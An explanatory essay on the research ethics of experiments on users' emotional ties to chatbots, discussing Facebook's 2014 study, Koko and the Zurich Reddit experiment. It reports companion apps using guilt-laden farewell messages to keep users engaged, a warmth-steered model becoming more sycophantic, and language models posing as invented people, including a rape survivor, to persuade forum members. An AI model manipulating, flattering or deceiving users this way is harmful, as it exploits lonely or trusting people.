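# The ethics of randomized experiments on users' emotional relationships with chatbots

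## What are these experiments, and what does research ethics ask of them?

Many people now talk to chatbots about their feelings, and some come to regard a chatbot as a friend or partner. Researchers and companies study these relationships with randomized experiments, or trials. They randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot, such as a warm one and a reserved one, and later compare how lonely, attached or dependent each group, or arm, has become. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, researchers can attribute a later difference between the arms to the chatbot rather than to the kind of person who would have chosen it. Companies run the same kind of experiment on their live products, usually without telling users, and call it an A/B test.

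Surveys are a poor substitute for randomized trials. It is hard to tell from a survey of users whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots. Surveys also reach only those who choose to answer, as the psychologist Rose Guingrich points out in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* A trial avoids much of this, but to find out whether a warmer chatbot makes people dependent, researchers have to give it to people and see whether they become dependent.

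For these trials, a companion chatbot is any conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. The definition has to be this wide because bonds often form by accident. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual path, in which a worker asks for help with a tense email, vents about the colleague, gets a sympathetic reply, and next time comes back with something more personal.

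### What researchers vary and what they measure

Warmth is the most direct thing to vary. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, meaning how far it invited a bond through humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure. To do this, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to this behaviour. Adding the direction made the replies warmer and subtracting it made them colder, so the researchers could set five levels. They also randomized the topic (the participant's own emotional life, or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

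The researchers preferred steering to written instructions partly because users can talk a chatbot out of them. In simulated conversations, a user asked the chatbot to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Models that took their persona from a prompt moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model, at strong settings, moved by less than 0.25. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also removes a small means of self-protection, because a participant who finds the chatbot too intimate cannot get it to back off just by asking.

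Researchers have also varied the chatbot's voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person to type, speak with a neutral voice or speak with an engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The two voices differed only in a short prompt, which told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" for the engaging voice and "formal, composed, and efficient" for the neutral one.

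Other experiments vary access to the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing games. Experiments can also focus more narrowly on farewell messages, the replies a user gets when trying to leave, which have an obvious commercial use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as guilt or hints of what the user would miss. The tactics significantly raised engagement in a general-population sample.

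The outcomes come mostly from questionnaires, and the wording of the items gives a better idea of them than their names do.

| Outcome | Sample item | Answers | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | "I lack companionship." | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | Fang and colleagues |
| Time with people | How many friends the person has seen or heard from since last week | none to nine or more | Fang and colleagues |
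| Separation distress | How strongly the person agrees that it makes them sad to have finished the week's chats | 0 to 100 | Kirk and colleagues |
| Emotional dependence | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Fang and colleagues |
| Problematic use | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Fang and colleagues |

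Loneliness and time with people concern a participant's life outside the chat, while separation distress, dependence and problematic use concern how hard a participant finds it to do without the chatbot. The instruments for these last three are newer and less refined. Fang and colleagues adapted their dependence items from a scale about dependence on other people, substituting the word "chatbot". Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with the single item in the table. To check the self-reports against behaviour, they also let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

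### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional reasons depend heavily on what a survey asks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots at all. In the same survey, 10% of all adults said they use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

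*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center three months later, classifies a much larger share of adult internet users in the United States, 27%, as "AI companion users". The category includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship, so the two surveys differ less than their headline figures suggest. Within the Elon group, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

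European figures vary more. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. They found that 28.9% on average had used chatbots for emotional support, from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in the United Kingdom. Kirk and colleagues surveyed UK adults earlier the same year and found that 33% had used them for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Both teams used online panels, and Amat-Lefort and colleagues defined emotional support broadly, including "personal reflection", so the UK level is quite uncertain. Even Pew's conservative figure of 10% amounts to more than 25 million American adults.

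### Three principles, and a line between research and practice

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still bases its regulations for human research on three principles from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission published in 1978. The abuses the commission had in mind included the Tuskegee study, whose researchers watched syphilis progress in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment from them.

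Respect for persons means that researchers treat people as capable of deciding for themselves and protect those whose capacity to decide is limited. In most studies, this means getting informed consent, so that people join freely after learning what the study involves and what the risks are. The commission split consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Someone who has read the whole form still hasn't consented if they misunderstood it or felt unable to refuse.

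Beneficence has two rules, to do no harm and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. The commission saw that these rules conflict, because people can only avoid harm if somebody has learned what is harmful, and learning it may expose someone to risk. The same reasoning is the best argument for chatbot trials. Millions of people already use these products, and if nobody tests how a chatbot's warmth affects them, they run the risk anyway and nobody learns from it.

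Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission warned against choosing subjects for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". A companion app's loneliest users could fit that whole description. They log in daily, they may have few other people to talk to, and they already trust the chatbot that the experimenter wants to change.

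An ethics board, usually called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, applies these principles before a study starts. Its members read the study plan, weigh the risks against the expected benefits, and check how the researchers will recruit people and what they will tell them. They then approve the study, demand changes or turn it down. Both of the large trials above went through review. Kirk and colleagues had approval from a departmental committee at Oxford and from an internal process at the AI Security Institute, while OpenAI and MIT went to an outside board, WCG IRB. Review can be quick. When the companion app Soulmate announced its closure in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks got approval from Syracuse University within about 24 hours to study how its users reacted, according to Scientific American. A board has more to consider when the researcher intends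 to cause the change, whereas Banks was studying a loss that somebody else had caused.

The Belmont Report distinguishes research from practice to determine which activities need ethical review. Practice aims solely at the well-being of a particular patient or client. Research tests a hypothesis to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that holds beyond the people studied. Under the report's rule, an activity with any element of research should be reviewed, even if it is also practice.

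Product testing fits this scheme badly. A company that runs an A/B test has a hypothesis and draws conclusions, which looks like research, but it may want the answer only to decide what to ship. It isn't practice either, since the aim is rarely just the good of the user in front of the screen. A defender of unreviewed testing can say that businesses have always tried things out on customers, and that a review for every new button colour would protect nobody. That seems right about button colours. The trouble is that the line follows the tester's purpose, and the user's exposure can be identical on either side of it: the same warm chatbot, the same four weeks, the same questionnaire. If an employee later decides to publish the results, nothing changes for the people who were in the test. (Which companies the law actually obliges to seek review is a separate matter.)

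### What sets a trial of attachment apart

Research ethics developed mostly around drugs, surgery and psychology laboratories. Much of it carries over to these trials, but some carries over poorly because the treatment is a relationship. People may have withdrawal symptoms when they stop taking a drug, but they don't mourn it as Soulmate's users mourned their companions. One user, who knew that his companion was software, told Banks that he felt he was "losing the love of my life". Scientific American reports that the depth of such bonds shows most clearly when a companion shuts down or suddenly changes after an update. In a trial, assigning an existing user to a new version therefore affects that person through the change itself, before the new version has had any effect of its own, and ending the trial affects them again.

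The outcome measured on the questionnaire may also be the harm. Researchers testing a blood-pressure drug hope to see blood pressure fall, whereas a trial of warmth that detects an effect on dependence has very likely made some participants more dependent. The difference is partly one of degree, since drug trials also record side effects, but those are seldom the main thing under study. A high score isn't always bad, however. People miss their friends, and Kirk and colleagues note that in healthy human relationships attachment deepens as the novelty wears off. They worry about attachment that grows while the sense of being understood declines. Researchers can't distinguish these from a single item on separation distress, so a board that wants to know how much harm a trial might do has to ask what else they will measure alongside it.

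Finally, the bond can weaken a participant's wish to leave. The right to withdraw at any time is the participant's last safeguard, and it presumes that someone who is doing badly will want to stop. The Belmont Report discusses prisoners, whose circumstances may subtly push them into volunteering. In a chatbot trial, the pressure can come from the treatment and build up after the participant has consented. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of companion users said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. Using data from the MIT and OpenAI trial, Shi and colleagues report that after a month of daily personal conversations, participants leaned more towards AI and less towards people for discussing personal issues. Someone whose preferences have shifted in this way may stay in a trial willingly, but it is hard to say whether that willingness counts for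 as much as it did on the first day.

### An invented case

Suppose a companion app has two million adult users. Its designers have built a warmer version, which discloses more about "itself", asks more personal questions and tells users that it looks forward to hearing from them. The company wants to compare it with the current version for four weeks, on 4,000 users who enter in four waves of 1,000. In each wave, the company randomly assigns 500 people to the warmer version and 500 to the current one. All participants get a weekly questionnaire on loneliness and dependence.

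The plan is ordinary by industry standards and includes only one user in 500. For the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues recruited people from a research platform, and 71.5% of them had never used a companion chatbot. By contrast, all 4,000 people in the invented trial already use one, and some will have done so for years.

The company has to decide whether to rely on a line in its terms of service for consent or ask each of the 4,000 participants for explicit agreement. If it asks, it also has to decide whether to tell them that the trial is about warmth, since knowing this may change how they answer the questionnaire. It has to decide whether the trial needs approval from a product manager, an internal panel, or an ethics board with no stake in the launch. It also needs a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that halts the trial for one participant, for an arm, or for everyone.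 Running the trial in waves lets the company check how the first 1,000 people are doing before it exposes the last 1,000, provided that it has decided beforehand which scores would make it stop.

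## What happened when people were tested without being asked?

In January 2012, Facebook altered what hundreds of thousands of users saw to learn whether this would change their emotions. It relied on its terms of service for consent, as the company in the invented case might. The experiment became a scandal two years later, when the results appeared in a journal, and much of the argument about testing products on users' feelings began there. Since then, the support service Koko and researchers at the University of Zurich have run experiments without consent that were more similar to tests on companion chatbot users.

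### The Facebook experiment

Facebook's News Feed shows users their friends' posts when they open the site. Friends write more than anyone can read, so an algorithm picks which posts to show. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that interfered with that choice for 689,003 people between 11 and 18 January 2012. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student. They wanted to know whether people catch emotions from each other's written words alone.

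The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, one withholding friends' posts that contained positive words and the other withholding those that contained negative words. A post needed only one word from the software's list to qualify, so "not happy" would have counted as positive. Each time a user loaded the feed, each qualifying post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the feed at the next visit. Each experiment had a control group, for which the software left out a similar share of posts at random.

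Kramer later described this as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content", in a statement that the law professor James Grimmelmann reprinted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) on his blog, The Laboratorium. That is fair for some participants. But 46.8% of all posts contained a positive word, so a person whose feed omitted 90% of those posts would have missed about 42% of the feed on a typical visit, compared with less than 5% for a person whose feed omitted 10% of them.

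The researchers then counted emotional words in the participants' own status updates. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). Participants who posted at all wrote about 200 words each that week, so those who saw fewer positive posts wrote roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

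People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a larger but less famous effect. Kramer and his co-authors present the study partly as a product test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and this number is probably more useful for that purpose. The same week of data thus served both a journal article and a business question, and the Belmont Report's distinction between research and practice is poorly suited to that overlap.

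It isn't clear that anyone's mood changed. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni doubted that it did and stressed how tiny the effects were (*In defense of Facebook*, 2014). Someone surrounded by gloomy posts may hold back good news without feeling any worse, and the researchers never asked participants how they felt.

But a tiny average effect is less reassuring than it looks. About 155,000 people in each arm posted. An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that all of them shifted very slightly, or that 2% of them, some 3,000 people, shifted by a whole standard deviation and the rest not at all. The published averages are consistent with either. Kramer and his co-authors also argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, and that reasoning applies to harms as well as benefits.

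### Did anyone consent, and did anyone review it?

The researchers made their claim to have consent in one sentence. They wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software had read the posts and no researcher had. All users accept that policy when they sign up, which the researchers described as "constituting informed consent for this research".

The policy in force at the time dated from September 2011. According to EPIC's *In re*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's file on the case, the policy listed uses of data such as keeping the site safe, measuring advertisements and suggesting friends, but did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added "data analysis, testing, research and service improvement" in May 2012, four months after the experiment. It publicly posted a marked-up comparison with the old version, as Benton's *Facebook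 Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* notes. When journalists noticed the dates in 2014, Facebook said that users had consented whether or not the policy used the word "research", as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*.

The missing word is embarrassing, but it matters less than the press coverage implied, because including it would not have produced informed consent either. Grimmelmann made this case in The Laboratorium's *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014), quoting the newer, more explicit policy. Under the Common Rule, the US federal rules for research on human subjects, researchers must normally tell people the purpose and length of a study, what will happen in it, the foreseeable risks, whom to contact, and that they may refuse or leave without penalty. Facebook told its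 users none of this. Grimmelmann also objected to treating privacy protection as a substitute for consent. Having software read the posts protects people's privacy, which is the main concern when researchers only observe, but these researchers had changed what people saw. He compared this to a drug trial, which nobody would call harmless just because only a computer had the record of who got the placebo.

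Accounts of the ethical review kept changing. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), first said that the researchers' university board had approved the study on the grounds that Facebook filters feeds all the time. She also said that Cornell's board had treated the data as a "pre-existing dataset", and told Retraction Watch that the data presumably existed by the time the researchers applied. Cornell said instead that its board had not needed to review the study, because Hancock had seen only results, never user data, and so was not directly engaged in human research. Facebook may have reviewed the plan internally, but no university board weighed the risks to the people in the experiment.

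Cornell's reasoning depends on what its researchers did, and Grimmelmann found conflicting accounts of this. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Cornell described Hancock and Guillory's role as "initial discussions", analysis of the results and help with writing. If the paper is right, two academics helped to plan an experiment on people and escaped review because a company carried it out. Grimmelmann later called this way of bypassing ethics boards "IRB laundering" in The Laboratorium's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015). One person who works with such boards told Relias Media, for *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, that they did not want to be involved with unethically collected data and expected the case to make boards more alert.

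In July 2014, PNAS attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice journals use to flag a problem without retracting the work. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Inder Verma (2014) wrote that the journal expects authors to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to do so when it collected the data. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Kramer apologised for how the paper described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, but did not address consent.

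### The critics and the defenders

*Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew Salganik's digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, attributes most of the outrage to two complaints: that participants had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms, and that no independent party had meaningfully reviewed the study. Grimmelmann's later law article, summarized in AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, adds that Facebook included minors without telling their parents and never debriefed anyone. Debriefing would have been easy, since Facebook knew exactly which accounts it had altered.

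Some critics wanted legal action. EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Facebook had deceived its users, and the Irish and British data protection authorities said they would look into the matter. Grimmelmann and a fellow law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, wrote to several authorities, including Maryland's attorney general. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* replied that the professors' reading of the law would make basic product experiments legally risky in all sorts of industries. This is a good objection to a rule that covers every test, but a much weaker one to a rule for tests meant to change how people feel.

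The best-known defence came from the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who wrote in *Nature* with five co-authors and on behalf of 27 other ethicists. They called the experiment controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They thought it altered feeds in much the same way as Facebook does every day. They also thought it perverse to let companies study their users for profit but punish the one that publishes its findings. The lack of consent didn't settle the matter for them, because an ethics board can sometimes waive consent for low-risk research. One of the co-authors, the philosopher Alex John London, was more reserved in Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014). London thought that Facebook should have sought outside review and would have done better to ask for consent, but that users could reasonably expect it to change the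 ranking for some of them.

The worry about secrecy is serious, and Grimmelmann shared it. He conceded that strict rules for academics alone would push research into industry, where oversight is weaker. He concluded that companies should come under the same rules as academics, whereas Meyer and her co-signatories concluded that critics should go easier on companies that publish. Their advice might well lead to more studies being published, but it concerns what to do after an experiment and doesn't show that Facebook treated the people in this one properly.

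The defenders could have made more of what the researchers were uncertain about. Kramer said that the team wanted to test a common worry, that friends' happy posts leave people feeling left out. Had the worry been correct, the people who lost positive posts would have been the lucky ones. So it is unfair to say, as many did, that Facebook set out to make people sad, and the uncertainty was a sound reason to randomize. It wasn't a reason for silence. Doctors start drug trials in the same uncertainty about which arm will do better, and they still ask their patients. (Meyer (2015) has since argued more broadly that people object to experiments while accepting untested changes that a company imposes on everyone.)

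### What the public objected to

London's claim about reasonable expectations is partly factual, and two research teams collected evidence relevant to it. In the first days of July 2014, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo described five experiments, including Facebook's, to 3,539 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks (*Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, 2014). Of the respondents who had already heard of Facebook's experiment, 47% said that the researchers should not be allowed to proceed, compared with 23% of the 2,102 who had not.

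The press coverage may have swayed the first group, or they may have learned something from it that the survey left out. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo deliberately did not mention that Facebook had not asked for consent. They concentrated on the respondents who had not heard of the study and randomly assigned them different versions of the scenario. The table shows only this group's answers.

| Experiment described | Should not proceed | Would not want someone they care about in it |
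|---|---|---|
| Facebook's, as run | 24% | 35% |
| The same, but adding posts, and only positive ones | 14% | 20% |
| The same, with a promise not to use the results for advertising | 32% | 42% |
| The same, but run by Twitter | 16% | 27% |
| University experiment that sent students fake emails to obtain their passwords | 29% | 45% |
| University experiment that redirected spam to a fake shop | 25% | 46% |

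Only the version with added positive posts differed reliably from the original after a correction for multiple comparisons. University ethics boards had approved both experiments in the last two rows, yet respondents liked them no better than Facebook's, so board approval evidently doesn't guarantee public approval. The survey also suggests that most people can accept a mild manipulation of a news feed when nobody mentions consent, which gives London some support.

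Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 comments that people had posted unprompted on 20 news articles about the Facebook study. Some commenters were upset to learn that Facebook experimented on people at all. Others had not realised that an algorithm selected their posts, and worried about missing a friend's call for help. Some already despised Facebook and scolded everyone else for being surprised, while others saw nothing wrong. The commenters rarely considered the benefits of the research, although ethics boards weigh benefits as well as risks. Many wanted to know whether they had been in the experiment, but had no way to find out.

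Hallinan and colleagues conclude that people objected for different reasons, so no single remedy would have satisfied them all. They cite a poll of *Guardian* readers in which 61% said the study surprised them and 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook. Commenters and newspaper readers are not a representative sample of Facebook's users, so these figures can't show what share of users would have objected. But they make it hard to argue that users in general expected this sort of experiment.

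A company can survey people before an experiment to find out whether they would object to it. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo had earlier run such a survey on a planned study of their own, which already had approval, and concluded from the answers that its benefits no longer seemed to outweigh its risks. In one case, they could also compare survey answers with the views of actual participants. Of their respondents who had not heard of the Facebook study, 7% disapproved of an experiment with fake security warnings, and between 3% and 8% of that experiment's participants thought it should not have gone ahead.

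### Koko and people in distress

Koko is a nonprofit peer-support service where people describe a problem anonymously and other users write back. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, to support about 4,000 people. A helper could have the model draft a reply, then edit it, send it or discard it. Morris reported that recipients rated these replies higher than replies people wrote alone, and that response times halved. But Koko dropped the feature. Morris wrote that the replies stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt empty.

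Readers took the announcement to mean that Koko had deceived distressed people and told them later. Morris denied this, saying that the feature was opt-in, that nobody had chatted with GPT-3 unknowingly, and that the replies carried a note that the Koko bot had helped write them. He admitted that he had worded the announcement badly. If his account is right, the recipients knew about the machine, so the most serious charge, that Koko deceived them, is wrong. But receiving a labeled message is not the same as consenting to a study. The helper opted in, while the person in distress learned of the model's involvement when the reply arrived. The episode also produced little knowledge. Helpers chose when to use a draft, so they may have used the model for easier messages, which could explain the higher ratings.

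Koko's other experiment drew less attention at first, although its participants were at greater risk. In August and September 2022, Koko looked for users aged 18 to 25 on platforms including Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram who posted any of more than a thousand terms that suggested a crisis. It directed them to a chatbot, which showed them a privacy policy and terms of service and asked what they were struggling with. Koko then randomly gave those at risk either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise. In the exercise, the chatbot asked users to name triggers, ways of coping and people they could turn to, offered cat pictures along the way, and ended with a safety plan and hotline information.

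Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, including Morris, published the results in 2023 as *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* in the *Journal of Behavioral and Cognitive Therapy*. Of the 374 participants, those who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness after ten minutes than those who received only the number, and they were more than twice as likely to report using the resources offered.

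The ethics board at Stony Brook University, where the senior author Jessica Schleider worked, had classed the project as "not human subjects research". Schleider explained that Koko's staff had designed the study and collected the data, and that the university team had only analysed records without names. Cornell had used similar reasoning in 2014, but this time the subjects were people Koko had selected because they seemed to be in danger. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the study inexcusable. Another critic pointed out that nothing in the design protected people whom the exercise made worse.

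Morris's defence is better than Facebook's. The comparison group got what platforms already offer, the other group got that and something more, and the participants themselves stood to gain. Morris also argued that a consent form in a crisis would drive many people away from help. That could happen if declining the study meant losing the help, but Koko could have given the hotline number to anyone who declined. Koko also already showed people in crisis a privacy policy and terms of service, and two plain sentences about the study would have been easier to read than either.

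### The Zurich experiment

Facebook and Koko could both say that a company had run the experiment, but a university ran the one on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a symbol called a delta to anyone who succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary people. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

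The model wrote as invented people whose lives fit its arguments, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one arm of the experiment, a second model first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to those traits. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human comments.

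The university said its ethics committee had called the planned study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The committee's opinions were only recommendations, and the researchers broke the forum's rules and informed nobody beforehand. The moderators said the researchers had later switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

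The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, to keep out anything harmful, and that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently. The second point is true of persuasion, since people on guard against a machine respond differently from people who trust a fellow member. But the moderators noted that OpenAI had already tested persuasion with posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members. Such a test is less realistic, but the researchers needed to show that the extra realism justified deceiving people who had come to talk to each other, some of them about rape. The committee had asked them for this kind of justification.

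At first the university defended the project, in which people had argued with invented rape survivors, and told the moderators that it yielded important insights at minimal risk. After the story broke, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, the university issued a warning to the lead investigator, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

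### From a news feed to a companion

The argument about consent applies almost unchanged to companion chatbots. Someone who accepts an app's terms in order to talk to a companion has not agreed to a trial of how attached that companion can make them. The argument that asking is impractical is weaker here. Facebook measured posts that people were writing anyway, and could at least argue that a notice would have changed what they wrote. The company in the invented case will send all its participants weekly questionnaires, so it will be in contact with them from the start, and they will notice that somebody is studying them. A consent screen before the first questionnaire would add very little work.

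Facebook's small effects don't carry over to the companion trial. For one week, Facebook showed people fewer of the posts their friends had written for a general audience, whereas a warmer companion changes every reply to a particular person for four weeks. The size of the planned trial also implies that the company expects a larger effect. With 2,000 people in each arm over the four waves, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. It would need about 39,000 people in each arm to have the same chance of detecting an effect the size of Facebook's largest. A company that settles for 4,000 users is therefore counting on an effect more than four times as big, though on a different measure, and can't also argue that the effect will be too small to matter.

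Public opinion about the Facebook experiment may also mislead the company. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's respondents minded the version that only added positive posts least. A warmer chatbot sounds similar, and the app's users might well approve of it in a survey. But the respondents were presumably thinking of sadness, which added positivity is unlikely to cause. With a companion the worry is dependence, which a more pleasant version could make worse. A survey would have to describe this risk to be useful.

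The Zurich deception applies only in part to a companion app, because users know they are talking to software. But the warmer version tells users that it looks forward to hearing from them and discloses things about a "self". These invented personal details serve to influence users, as the rape survivor's story did, even if users who know what the chatbot is can discount them. How far lonely users do so is uncertain.

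Finding out afterwards is also likely to hurt companion app users more than it hurt Facebook's users. Facebook's users learned that a company had tampered with what they saw of their friends, but the friends were real and had done nothing. Hallinan and colleagues describe the platform as a third party to social media research, whose relationship with users begins before a study and outlasts it. In a companion app, the company controls the only other party to the relationship. A user who learns in week five that the companion became more affectionate because of a random assignment may wonder which of its earlier kindnesses were also tests. An honest debriefing would cause that doubt, but if the company skipped the debriefing, the user might learn the same thing later from a journalist.

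## What have the consented trials done to the people in them?

Five randomized trials from 2025 and 2026 give the best evidence so far of what such experiments do to people who volunteer for them. Three have come up already: the UK trial of warmth by Kirk and colleagues, the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, and the Replika trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. In the fourth, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) gave new students either a chatbot or another student to text, as UBC News reports in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). In the fifth, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks.

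| Trial | Participants | Length | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Five levels of relationship-seeking, from cold to very warm |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 28 days | Nine conditions: text or one of two voices, combined with one of three kinds of topic |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 21 days | Replika and word games |
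| Li, Dunn and colleagues, as UBC News reports | 296 first-semester students | 14 days | A supportive chatbot, a fellow student, and a one-sentence diary |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 14 days | Two weeks without AI assistants and one day without them |

Every participant in the two largest trials talked to a chatbot throughout, so those trials can show whether one chatbot affects people differently from another, but not whether a month of chatting is better or worse than a month without it. Kirk and colleagues partly made up for this with a second study, in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in a single session and answered a survey about a month later. They drew participants for both studies from the same pool but did not randomly assign them to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within either.

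### Warmth and attachment

Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a reply that kept its distance. They used these pairs to train a steering vector for the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The vector is a list of numbers that represents the direction in the model's activations that controls warmth. The researchers set the dose with a multiplier, adding the whole vector at +1, half of it at +0.5, and nothing at 0. At −0.5 and −1 they subtract half or all of it.

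The researchers tested the scale on 297 people. The relationship-seeking they perceived rose linearly with the multiplier, and they did not find the replies less coherent. The researchers left out stronger settings, which made the model worse at standard tests of ability. They also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour, and the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, which is on the warm side of the scale.

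The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some of the effects on participants may therefore come from flattery. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know which trait to remove, but it makes little practical difference to a company, since a warmer companion would probably flatter more too.

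In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their attachment grew over the same period. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, somewhat faster with the warm ones, and was 6 points higher on average with the warm ones. Participants also felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as a split between "liking" and "wanting", terms from addiction research for enjoying something and being driven to seek it.

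Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, which makes it harder to interpret. When participants were asked in the first three weeks whether they were sad that the chats had finished, the chats were due to resume on Monday. In the fourth week, the chats were over. Perhaps attachment had been building all along and only became visible then, or perhaps people are sadder when chats end than when they pause for a weekend.

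Attachment peaked at around +0.5. Participants liked the warmest version, +1, less and became less attached to it, possibly because so much emotion from a machine put them off. The company in the invented case therefore can't assume that its current version is the safe one. If that version is already near the peak, the warmer one might leave its users less attached than those in the comparison arm.

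When the researchers announced at the end of the trial that the servers would shut down, 44% of participants stayed to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Those who stayed had higher separation distress than those who left (65.6 points versus 35.9), so the choice reflects attachment to some degree.

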